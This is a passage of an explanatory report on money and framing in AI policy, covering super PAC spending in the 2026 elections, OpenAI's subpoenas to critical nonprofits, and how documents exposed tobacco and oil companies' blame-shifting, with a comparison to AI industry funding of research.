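Estimates of the money spent on Bores's side vary. Transformer's tracker puts spending by Public First's Democratic arm at $15 million, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives $19 million for all the committees that favour safety rules. One of those other committees, Dream NYC, spent more than $1.7 million, and its main backers were an employee of Anthropic and an employee of OpenAI, according to ArcaMax. By either estimate, Bores's supporters spent about twice as much as Leading the Future.

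Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Leading the Future shouldn't be credited with the result, because Lasher was the favourite and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million opposing Bores, but Lasher's policy on AI was much the same. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety, and on election night he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

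Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who sees what happened to Bores may decide not to write a bill. If so, the money mainly affects people who never appear in the filings, and nobody can count the bills they didn't write. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began donating to candidates open to AI regulation because he feared that politicians would stay silent for this reason.

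The signal may not have had its intended effect. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Brad Carson, who designed Public First, told The Information that the result was a "tactical defeat" but hoped it would rouse support for his side. In the November general election, both networks avoided close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

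Leading the Future's largest outlay in a competitive race that autumn was about $5 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Stan reports that Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

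Success rates can mislead because most candidates for Congress run in seats that one party is nearly certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines Fairshake's boast of winning 86 of 93 races. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats, so it could report a similarly high success rate without having changed any result.

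### What the advertisements talked about

Most of the advertisements didn't mention AI. They dealt with immigration, Donald Trump and health care, according to a summary on Particle News. This makes sense if a committee aims to elect a friendly legislator. When the research firm Blue Rose asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other. A Texas voter who saw a commercial about the border couldn't tell from it that the sponsor cared about software companies' liability.

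The Manhattan race was an exception, and both sides claimed to want safety. Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities, though one of Palantir's founders was a donor to Leading the Future. One advertisement included the question, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Public First's committee praised Bores as a computer engineer who had seen the dangers and written a law to "hold big tech accountable".

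Both messages differ from what the donors say elsewhere. Andreessen thinks the fears are exaggerated, but the committee he paid for presented itself to Manhattan's Democrats as protecting children. Many of Public First's donors fear extinction, but its commercial was about big technology companies. Campaign consultants choose words that voters already like, so election advertising is a fairly good guide to public opinion but a poor one to a donor's beliefs.

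Critics on the left doubt that the two networks differ much. According to an opinion article in The Nation (2026), the committees linked to OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all opposed candidates who promised to take on the AI lobby. One was Nida Allam, who challenged Representative Valerie Foushee in North Carolina. Public First's Democratic arm spent $1.6 million supporting Foushee. This is evidence that the network will back an incumbent against a sharper critic of the industry, but one race can't show that it generally does.

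By November, more voters were thinking about AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks cite a poll in which 56 percent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more named corruption or the cost of living. They say it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. The networks may have spent $64 million between them on an issue that people were already noticing because of their electricity bills.

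### Do funders choose people who agree, or change what they say?

When a donor who fears extinction funds a researcher who writes about it, either the donor picked someone who already agreed (selection) or the researcher adjusted to the donor (influence). A list of grants looks the same in both cases, but dates can help to separate them. Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, a large American research organisation, published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, ten years before Open Philanthropy was an independent organisation, so he hardly needed its money to persuade him. Without that date, RAND's funding would look like money buying policy, because RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and Politico reported that its staff had helped to draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI.

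Donors can change public debate without changing anyone's mind, by choosing which researchers to fund. Suppose that 100 researchers each write one article a year on AI, and that ten of them write about extinction. A donor then pays those ten to write full time, and they produce ten articles each a year. Articles about extinction rise from 10 percent of the total to 53 percent (100 out of 190), even though every author is sincere. A reader who took the number of articles as a measure of expert opinion would be badly misled. The same arithmetic applies if a foundation pays ten researchers to write about bias.

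Economists have measured influence by following the same organisations over time. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and four colleagues studied comments that companies and nonprofits sent to American regulators between 2003 and 2016. Shortly after receiving money from a company's foundation, a nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. The timing suggests that companies don't only pick groups that already agree with them, though they may give just when they expect a group to comment anyway.

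Research on scientists suggests the opposite. Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied US National Institutes of Health grants for particular topics and found that it took a great deal of money to move a scientist even slightly away from existing work. Funders therefore seem to get mostly people who were already moving toward the topics they fund, although a student who hasn't yet chosen a subject may be easier to move than the established scientists Myers studied.

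Money seems to buy access to politicians more reliably than it buys their votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) helped a campaign group request meetings with 191 congressional offices and randomly chose which offices would be told that the attendees were donors. Those offices made senior staff or the member of Congress available three to four times as often as the others. Because the choice was random, selection can't explain the difference.

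Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of AI funding. The records needed for one are public, since Coefficient Giving and the large foundations list their grants, and nonprofits submit comments on AI rules to public dockets. A researcher could test whether groups begin to emphasize extinction after a grant from Coefficient Giving, or bias after one from Ford. Until someone does, a grant is good evidence that the funder likes what a group says, but weak evidence that the group says it because of the funder.

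### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025, while Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional company, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plans. It asked about their funding and any connection with Musk. The nonprofits included the Future of Life Institute, the youth-led group Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog.

Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy brought the papers to his home at dinner time, and that OpenAI also wanted his private messages about SB 53, the California safety bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI asked for the names of all its funders, and that insurers then refused to cover the group because of the dispute. Both organisations said Musk had not funded them.

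OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that several groups had begun to oppose the restructuring soon after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. He argued that it was reasonable to ask who was funding them. That is a fair question about Musk, who runs a rival AI company and had once given the Future of Life Institute $10 million. But Kwon's argument doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

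A subpoena is a small expense for a company with OpenAI's revenue, but answering one can occupy a group with two or three employees for months and frighten off donors, who may have lawful reasons to stay anonymous. Voluntary disclosure would avoid this, and it would have to apply to companies too. OpenAI has never published a full list of the academics and organisations it pays.

### Who funds the critics?

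Several of the industry's critics depend on the same few foundations. Birhane and colleagues, who counted methods of regulatory capture in news reports, disclose funding from MacArthur, Omidyar and Luminate. The last two are both organisations of the billionaire Pierre Omidyar. The researchers' laboratory in Dublin opened in 2024 with about €1.5 million from the three funders. Tech Oversight, which tracks the large companies' political spending, also began with money from Omidyar Network. The Intercept, for years Omidyar's own project, published both Ochigame's charge that companies invented "ethical AI" and Sledge's analysis of the super PACs.

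Selection is the more likely explanation here too. Birhane was publishing criticism of AI training data by 2020, four years before the laboratory opened. The funders also have much less to gain financially than an AI company does, and the researchers named them openly. But MacArthur and Omidyar Network belong to Humanity AI, a coalition that has promised $500 million to put people ahead of machines and so has some stake in the claim that AI companies have captured the government. The researchers' evidence gives the least support to the conclusion that suits these funders best, which is that capture is an emergency.

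Election spending is easier to check than most other funding because everyone uses the same federal filings. White is a critic of the industry who is funded by reader subscriptions, and Transformer has indirect support from Coefficient Giving. Their trackers put Public First's spending on Bores at $13.2 million in October and $15 million in December. Late filings or different counting methods could explain the gap.

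## How was it shown that tobacco and oil companies used framing to shift blame?

Funding records can show who might gain from a framing, but not why anyone promoted it. Historians, journalists and judges have learned more about the motives of cigarette and oil companies because lawsuits and leaks let them read what executives wrote to one another.

### The "Frank Statement" and the memo about doubt

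In December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. New research had linked smoking with lung cancer, and the companies wanted a common response. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran from the floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building (TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*).

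On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers and reached about 43 million Americans. They wrote that experiments on mice weren't conclusive and that they believed their products were not harmful. They promised that the committee would support research into all aspects of tobacco and health, under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" (Tobacco Industry Research Committee, 1954). In this framing, the link between smoking and cancer was an open question, and the companies were paying to answer it.

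That position wasn't absurd in 1954, when the main studies of smokers were only a few years old. The US Surgeon General didn't conclude that smoking causes lung cancer until 1964. But some of the industry's scientists already had fewer doubts. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the research in February 1953 and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958, three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American companies and laboratories and reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed smoking causes lung cancer.

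The most famous tobacco document is a 1969 proposal for an advertising campaign, written at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Its author wrote that "doubt is our product" because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The proposal is strong evidence that the campaign was meant to create doubt, but it doesn't reliably show what the author privately knew. The author also called the belief that smoking causes cancer a false conviction, and hoped that a controversy would give the company a chance to present the "real facts".

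Other industry documents show more clearly what the companies knew. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote that nicotine is addictive and that the company was therefore selling an addictive drug. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, described its strategy of nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He said the strategy also included defending the public's right to smoke without urging anyone to do it.

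### How the documents came out

In 1994 an anonymous sender delivered about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. They probably came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had secretly copied documents at a law firm working for the company. Lawsuits then produced far more. Two settlements in 1998, one with Minnesota and one with most other states, and a later federal ruling require the tobacco companies to publish the internal documents they hand over in lawsuits about smoking and health. The university's archive now holds more than 14 million documents, according to *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*.

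The archive is still incomplete. Companies can withhold papers that they prepared for litigation or that contain trade secrets. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*, another study based on the archive, lists dozens of missing documents, including drafts of the companies' presentations to the institute's experts.

The federal ruling came from a civil case that the Justice Department brought in 1999 under a racketeering law written mainly for organised crime. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the main cigarette companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public. They had falsely denied that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive, and had marketed "light" cigarettes as less harmful when they knew otherwise. Much of her opinion, which ran to more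 than 1,600 pages, compared the companies' public statements with their internal ones.

The companies objected that a court can't create an intention to deceive by adding together what different employees knew. The objection matters for any charge about a company's motives, because the scientist who knows the danger and the publicist who denies it may never have met. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009. It didn't settle the general question, because it found enough evidence that the executives behind the statements knew they were false. The appeals court had already decided that the law didn't let Kessler make the companies give up their past profits, so she instead ordered them to publish corrections, which they began to do in 2017.

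### "Freedom of choice"

Besides casting doubt on the science, the tobacco industry defended itself by arguing that smokers had chosen to smoke. In *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation*, Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) found that the companies rarely used the phrase "personal responsibility" and preferred "freedom of choice". In public relations, they used it to mean liberty and the right to smoke, but in court they used it to mean that people who chose to smoke were solely to blame for their injuries.

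The case of Rose Cipollone shows how much money could depend on that argument. She smoked for about forty years and died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1988 a New Jersey jury found that one manufacturer, Liggett, had failed to warn her of the danger before 1966, but that she was 80 percent responsible. Under state law, anyone more than half to blame recovered nothing on such a claim. The jury did award her husband $400,000 because of promises in Liggett's advertising, but an appeals court overturned the award and the family eventually dropped the case.

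The jury had some grounds for its view, since cigarette packets had carried warnings since 1966 and many smokers had quit. But the defence is hard to reconcile with the campaign of doubt, because people can knowingly accept a risk only if they believe it exists. It also fails if smokers can't easily stop. Paul Knopick, a Tobacco Institute official, recorded in 1980 that the industry's lawyers understood this: "We can't defend continued smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'."

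Knopick's memo shows that the industry had a motive for denying addiction. In April 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive, 31 years after Yeaman had written that it was. The Justice Department investigated but never charged them with perjury. It is difficult to prove that someone doesn't believe what they say, even when a colleague's memo contradicts it.

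### Cigarettes, sofas and fire marshals

Cigarettes also start fires, often when a smoker falls asleep and drops one on a bed or sofa. In 2010, home fires started by smoking materials killed about 540 Americans, 23 percent of all home fire deaths (*Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths*). Manufacturers can reduce the danger by adding bands of less porous paper, so that a cigarette tends to go out if nobody draws on it.

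Legislators first tried to require cigarettes that are less likely to start fires in 1974, but the first law to take effect was New York's, in 2004, according to *Impact of reduced ignition propensity cigarette regulation on consumer smoking behavior*. By 2011 every state had such a law. The laws require that no more than a quarter of the cigarettes in a laboratory test burn along their full length.

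During those thirty years, the industry argued that a safer cigarette would be impractical or that smokers would dislike it. It also turned attention to what the cigarette fell on. Fires could be blamed on flammable sofas, which furniture makers would have to fix, or on careless smokers, whom firefighters could teach to be careful. From the early 1980s the Tobacco Institute gave fire departments and their national organisations money for fire-safety education. These groups would otherwise have been natural supporters of a cigarette law.

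Peter Sparber, a former vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, advised the National Association of State Fire Marshals for free while the institute was paying him as a consultant. In the early 1990s the marshals asked federal regulators to set fire standards for upholstered furniture. The *Chicago Tribune* described the arrangement in 2012, using papers from the tobacco archive.

The tobacco industry's framing could work without false claims about furniture. These fires need both a burning cigarette and something that catches fire, and sofas that resist smouldering do save lives. The fire marshals may well have wanted safer furniture even without Sparber's involvement. The framing served the industry because it presented safer furniture as the only remedy, when cigarettes less likely to start fires would also have worked.

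There is less evidence of what the tobacco industry privately knew about cigarette fires than about cancer. In the 1980s, Philip Morris worked on a less fire-prone cigarette under the name Project Hamlet. In 1987, a government study group that included industry representatives concluded that such cigarettes were technically feasible and might be commercially feasible. The industry's doubts about sales could have been honest at the time, since a working prototype doesn't prove that smokers would buy the product. Those doubts became harder to maintain in 2000, when Philip Morris began selling a brand with banded paper.

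### What Exxon's scientists knew and what Mobil advertised

The case against the oil companies also started with internal company documents. In 2015 journalists at Inside Climate News and the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Exxon had studied global warming seriously in the 1970s and 1980s. ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, accused the journalists of picking out misleading quotations and invited the public to read all the documents.

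For *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017), Geoffrey Supran and the science historian Naomi Oreskes, both then at Harvard, collected 187 documents, including the papers ExxonMobil had offered in its own defence. They compared these with "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles. Mobil ran advertorials in the *New York Times* every Thursday from 1972 until it merged with Exxon, and ExxonMobil continued them afterwards. For each document, Supran and Oreskes recorded whether the writer accepted or doubted that warming is real and human-caused, that it is serious, and that people can do something about it.

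| | Documents | Took a position on the cause | Of those, accepted human-caused warming | Of all documents, doubted that it could be solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83 percent | 3 percent |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80 percent | 9 percent |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66 percent | 19 percent |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12 percent | 64 percent |

In 81 percent of the advertorials that took a position on the cause, the company expressed only doubt. A 1997 advertorial said scientists couldn't predict with certainty whether temperatures would rise. In 1979 an Exxon employee had written that the most widely held theory predicted "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". A 2000 advertorial used temperature data from the Sargasso Sea, part of the Atlantic, to suggest that recent warming might be natural. The scientist who produced the data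 called this "very misleading".

The figure of 80 percent for internal documents excludes some early doubts. Supran and Oreskes didn't count doubts about whether warming was real if they were written by 1990, or doubts about human responsibility if they were written by 1995, because the UN's climate panel hadn't yet reached those conclusions. If those doubts are counted, only 17 percent of the internal documents accept human-caused warming outright, 61 percent mix acceptance with doubt, and 22 percent express only doubt. Excluding the early doubts is fair, since an Exxon scientist who wrote in 1982 that warming wasn't yet detectable was right to be cautious. But the headline numbers alone make the memos seem more confident than they were.

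The comparison with the peer-reviewed papers doesn't have this problem. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, company scientists accepted human-caused warming in their published papers in the same years that the company cast doubt on it in paid advertisements. But the papers had a small audience. Half of them had 21 citations or fewer, while millions of people read the newspaper.

Later work strengthened the evidence of what Exxon knew about global warming. Supran (2024), in *Written Testimony submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee On The Budget*, describes a study of every available warming projection that Exxon's and ExxonMobil's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the measure, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were consistent with the warming that followed. On average, the scientists projected warming of about 0.2 °C per decade.

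Internal planning documents show the purpose of the framing. By 1980 Exxon had a "Communications Plan" on the greenhouse effect, aimed at opinion leaders who weren't scientists. In papers from 1988 and 1989 its staff proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. One staff member also advised the company to put more emphasis on the cost of addressing the greenhouse effect. In 1998 a group that included Exxon, Chevron and the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science.

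### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil has attacked the study's methods and its authors. Its vice-president for research and development, Vijay Swarup, made the most substantial criticism in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020). He argued that the internal documents came mostly from Exxon and the early advertorials from Mobil, which was a separate company until 1999. If so, the study compared one firm's knowledge with another firm's publicity. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* reports his other complaint, that the researchers examined only a tiny part of Mobil's advertorials, from a collection compiled by the campaign group Greenpeace.

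The objection that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999 was a good one, and it led Supran and Oreskes to look for more evidence. *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) cites a 1983 report in which Mobil's staff described the greenhouse effect, warned of possible flooding in coastal cities and noted that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. Mobil therefore knew the basic science more than a decade before it ran most of its advertisements casting doubt on climate change. The merged company continued to publish such doubts after 1999, when it had both firms' scientists and papers.

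To address the complaint about selection, Supran and Oreskes searched the newspaper's archive and examined 1,448 advertisements. Most had nothing to do with climate, and only 61 took a position on the cause of warming. For the original period, 1989 to 2004, adding the new advertisements lowered the share expressing only doubt from 81 to 72 percent and raised the share accepting human-caused warming from 12 to 21 percent. The researchers say this reinforced their conclusion. The conclusion did hold up in a much wider search, but the new advertisements made the company look slightly better.

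Even with both answers, the evidence about purpose is incomplete. Exxon made the plans to emphasise uncertainty, while Mobil ran the newspaper advertorials that appeared before the merger. A former Mobil public affairs officer used the phrase "semantic infiltration" for shaping public debate through language, but the phrase describes a general technique, not a plan for climate change.

ExxonMobil also hired Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert in the analysis of texts, to review the study. She wrote that "the coding scheme shows bias", according to The American Spectator's *The #ExxonKnew Climate Change Smear Campaign*. The same opinion article points out that Oreskes had posted in 2015, before the research, that of course Exxon had deliberately misled the public. That is a fair reason to check the work closely, especially since one of the two authors classified every document. To test the method,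 both classified 36 documents separately, and they agreed on the overall position on the cause of climate change for 89 percent of them. Agreement between two people with the same opinions can't rule out a shared bias, but ExxonMobil hasn't said which documents they got wrong.

Each side also questions the other's funding. ExxonMobil paid for Neuendorf's review, which no academic journal has published. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2017 study and has supported groups that are suing oil companies. Oreskes billed a law firm involved in such suits for 3.5 hours spent checking the history in a legal brief. These interests matter less than they would in most disputes, because the memos and advertisements are public and a sceptical reader can compare them.

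Supran and Oreskes took no position on whether ExxonMobil had broken the law. In 2019 the company won a case in New York over what it had told investors about the future cost of climate rules.

### From doubt to consumer demand

By the mid-2000s, ExxonMobil's advertorials had mostly stopped disputing climate science. In a 2021 paper in the journal *One Earth*, Supran and Oreskes studied the language the company used instead. They used software to compare 180 documents, mostly from their earlier work, and find terms that were unusually common in the public or the private ones.

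To illustrate such a comparison with invented numbers, suppose "demand" appears 60 times in 20,000 words of advertisements and 40 times in 100,000 words of internal papers. If the word were used at the same rate in both, we would expect about 17 uses in the advertisements and 83 in the internal papers. The log-likelihood ratio, a standard test, measures the gap between the expected and actual counts. Here it is 95, and a value above about 11 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

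*ExxonMobil Wants You to Take Responsibility for Climate Change, Study Says* (Worland, 2021) reports that the company wrote of "consumers", "energy demand" and people's "needs" in public, while its staff wrote internally of "fossil fuel combustion" and the "source" of emissions. Of the 15 ExxonMobil advertorials from 2005 onwards that accepted human-caused warming, 14 did so only by implication, and 13 used the word "risk". Inside Climate News' *From Denial to Ambiguity* reports that Supran and Oreskes compare this to the tobacco companies, which began to speak of "risks" when they faced lawsuits in the 1990s. The word let them acknowledge the science without admitting that their products killed people.

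This is weaker evidence than the 2017 study. Part of the difference in wording comes from the kind of document, since an engineer writing to colleagues will mention combustion and a company addressing newspaper readers will mention consumers. The two vocabularies are also compatible, because most of the carbon dioxide from a barrel of oil enters the air when a customer burns it, so demand is part of the cause. The company left out its own effort to keep demand high through advertising and lobbying against alternatives. ExxonMobil's spokesman called the paper part of a litigation strategy.

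Oil companies have also used the argument about demand in court, much as cigarette makers used freedom of choice. In 2018 Judge William Alsup dismissed a suit in which San Francisco and Oakland wanted oil companies to pay for protection against rising seas. He asked whether it would be fair to blame "those who supplied what we demanded". A higher court later set aside his ruling because of a dispute over which court should hear the case. Alsup's words show that the framing is persuasive, but not that the companies' publicity persuaded him, since he could have reached that view without reading any advertisement.

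### BP and the carbon footprint

The best-known example of shifted blame in the climate debate is BP's promotion of the personal carbon footprint. The ecologist William Rees had introduced the "ecological footprint" in the early 1990s. Between 2004 and 2006, BP spent more than $100 million a year advertising itself as "Beyond Petroleum". As part of that campaign, it asked people to calculate their own footprints on its website, and 278,000 people did so in 2004. In 2007, Oxford's dictionary makers chose "carbon footprint" as their word of the year.

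In WBUR's *How big oil helped push the idea of a carbon footprint* (2023), Supran says that BP "seemingly" coined the phrase "carbon footprint", or at least introduced and popularised it, which is more careful than the common claim that BP invented it. The phrase might have spread without BP's campaign, which coincided with growing public concern about climate change and the release of Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006.

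BP's motive is harder to establish than Exxon's. Creative directors at the advertising agency Ogilvy & Mather proposed the carbon footprint calculator after BP's chief executive asked for a greener image (OpenMind's *Deconstructing the carbon footprint*). This fits a plan to shift responsibility onto drivers, but it also fits an ordinary wish to look modern and helpful. Supran's testimony cites the communication scholar Julie Doyle, who argues that BP used the campaign to remove itself from the problem. She was discussing television advertisements in which passers-by talked about their own emissions. But in a printed advertisement from the same campaign, *What on earth is a carbon footprint?* (2004), BP also invited readers to "see how we're reducing ours".

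Inside Climate News reports that researchers haven't been able to obtain internal documents from other oil companies like the set they have for Exxon. Without them, critics can show that the carbon footprint served BP's interests and that BP paid to promote it, but not that anyone at the company chose it to shift the blame. Evidence about its effect is also limited. Supran cites a 2020 experiment in which messages about individual behaviour made people less willing to act on climate change, either alone or together, but the experiment didn't test BP's campaign.

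### A lobbyist on the carbon tax

A company can also avoid responsibility by supporting a remedy it doesn't expect to get. ExxonMobil has publicly favoured a carbon tax since January 2009, when Congress was preparing to limit emissions with tradable permits instead. In 2021 reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, posed as recruiters and secretly recorded a video call with Keith McCoy, one of ExxonMobil's senior lobbyists in Washington. Channel 4 News broadcast it that June.

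McCoy said that a carbon tax wasn't going to happen, because nobody would propose a tax on all Americans. He called ExxonMobil's support for it a "talking point" for when people asked what the company was in favour of. He also said that the company had aggressively fought some of the science and had joined "shadow groups" to oppose early climate efforts, and that this was legal.

ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, said the comments didn't represent the company's position, and McCoy apologised. That August the Climate Leadership Council, a group that campaigns for a carbon tax, suspended ExxonMobil's membership.

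The recording is unusually direct evidence of motive, but it comes from McCoy alone, who thought he was being considered for a job and may have wanted to sound shrewd. He was also explaining in 2021 a policy that other people had adopted in 2009. ExxonMobil's 2018 promise of $1 million to a campaign for the tax is evidence that its support was more than a talking point, but the sum is very small for an oil company. Internal papers from 2009 on why the company endorsed the tax would be better evidence than the recording or the promise.

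### Knowledge, contradiction and purpose

The successful cases combine three kinds of evidence: proof of what people in the company privately knew, public statements that contradicted it, and a document that connects those statements to a purpose. Each has an innocent explanation on its own. A company may know of a danger without misleading anyone about it. Its public statements may contradict its scientists because the publicity department never read their reports. Someone who plans to influence opinion may believe the message, as the writer of the 1969 memo perhaps did.

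| Case | Private knowledge | Contrary public message | Document showing purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | Strong, from several companies | Strong | Strong: the memos of 1969 and 1972 |
| Addiction and free choice | Strong at Brown & Williamson | Strong | Strong: Knopick's memo of 1980 |
| Cigarette fires | Moderate: prototypes, but uncertain sales | Moderate: furniture does matter | Fairly strong: payments to Sparber and fire-safety groups |
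| Exxon and Mobil on climate science | Strong for both | Strong | Strong for Exxon, weaker for Mobil |
| ExxonMobil on consumer demand | Strong | Weak: demand is part of the cause | Weak |
| BP's carbon footprint | Not in dispute | Weak: individuals do have footprints | None found |
| ExxonMobil's carbon tax | One lobbyist's word | Moderate, if he was right | The same lobbyist's word |

The evidence is strongest where companies denied a fact, such as nicotine being addictive, because an internal memo can contradict the denial. It is weakest where they emphasised a convenient part of the truth, such as the fact that drivers burn petrol. Showing that this kind of framing was meant to shift blame depends almost entirely on documents about its purpose, which companies rarely publish by choice. Philip Morris's reasons for supporting regulation, for example, are known mainly because lawsuits had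 made its internal documents public.

The differences between the cases also reflect who was sued. State governments sued the cigarette companies and could demand their documents, but BP's advertising campaign never received that scrutiny. The empty cell in BP's row may mean that no such plan existed, or that nobody with subpoena power has looked for one.

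## How far does the comparison with tobacco and oil hold for AI?

Cigarette and oil companies cast doubt on dangers that their own scientists had confirmed. Several AI companies instead warn of a catastrophe that many outsiders consider unlikely. This is the main difference between the industries, and it affects what an investigator with subpoena power should look for.

### Denying a danger and announcing one

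AI companies warn of danger in more than open letters and speeches. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) found that safety and risk dominate OpenAI's discussion of ethics in its public documents.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested after he vetoed SB 1047, uses tobacco and oil as examples of industries that misrepresented evidence. The report says it doesn't mean to suggest that AI companies share those industries' motives. It notes that many American AI companies have acknowledged the need for transparency and published safety frameworks, but that it is too early to know whether the companies will live up to them.

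The memos in the tobacco cases were damaging because they showed that the companies knew of the danger. If an AI company publicly warns of a danger, a damaging memo would show executives dismissing it in private or planning to exaggerate it for investors. Investigators would still need evidence of private knowledge, a contrary public message and a purpose, but the executives would have to be less worried in private than in public.

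This reversal applies only to dangers that a company announces, such as extinction. The same company could exaggerate a distant danger and, like a cigarette maker, hide a present one, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm. It therefore makes more sense to compare the industries one harm at a time.

AI companies may also have more reason than cigarette makers to fix their products, because nobody has found a way to make cigarettes safe. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, the computer scientist Mohamed Abdalla agreed with his host that technology, unlike cigarettes, is here to stay. He thought this gave companies some incentive to behave responsibly, but that a company that gave up profits to do so would lose customers to competitors that didn't.

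### Voluntary codes and careless users

Cigarette makers adopted their own advertising code in April 1964, three months after the Surgeon General's report, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was preparing to require health warnings. The next year Congress passed a mild labelling law that also stopped the states and the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969.

OpenAI asked for a similar combination of voluntary measures and preemption in 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the submission in which the company sought relief from state AI laws and proposed a "voluntary partnership between the federal government and the private sector". The comparison is weaker for Anthropic, which has asked for binding rules. Voluntary codes also haven't always prevented legislation. Several companies were already publishing safety frameworks when California made them compulsory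 for large developers.

Technology companies have also paid for research that directs attention to users. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial distraction", in which a company funds research, often sound, on other causes of a harm to which its product contributes. Coca-Cola, for example, funded work on obesity and lack of exercise. The paper puts a Facebook study in the same category because the study attributed political polarisation more to users than to the company's algorithm.

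Members of the same team then examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals for *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). In 49 percent, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20 percent of all the articles disclosed such a tie. Ties were more common than usual in research on why people share misinformation and less common in research on how platforms work.

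This pattern fits the charge that companies steer research towards users, but the team acknowledges that it can't prove the charge. Companies may simply find it easier to cooperate on experiments with users than to give outsiders access to their algorithms. The study also concerns social media, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbot companies.

### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) is the best-known comparison between technology and tobacco funding. Its title refers to Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris's covert effort to find scientists who would testify against rules on second-hand smoke.

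The brothers listed 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and searched their websites and CVs for ties to 14 large technology companies. "Direct funding" in the table means a grant or award to the professor at any time. "Any tie" also includes jobs, internships and support during graduate study. The last column shows the range of possible results, from none of the professors with unknown funding having ties to all of them having ties.

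| Professors | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of those known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52 percent | 29 to 73 percent |
| AI, direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58 percent | 36 to 74 percent |
| AI ethics, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58 percent | 39 to 71 percent |
| All, any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84 percent | 47 to 91 percent |
| AI, any tie | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88 percent | 56 to 93 percent |
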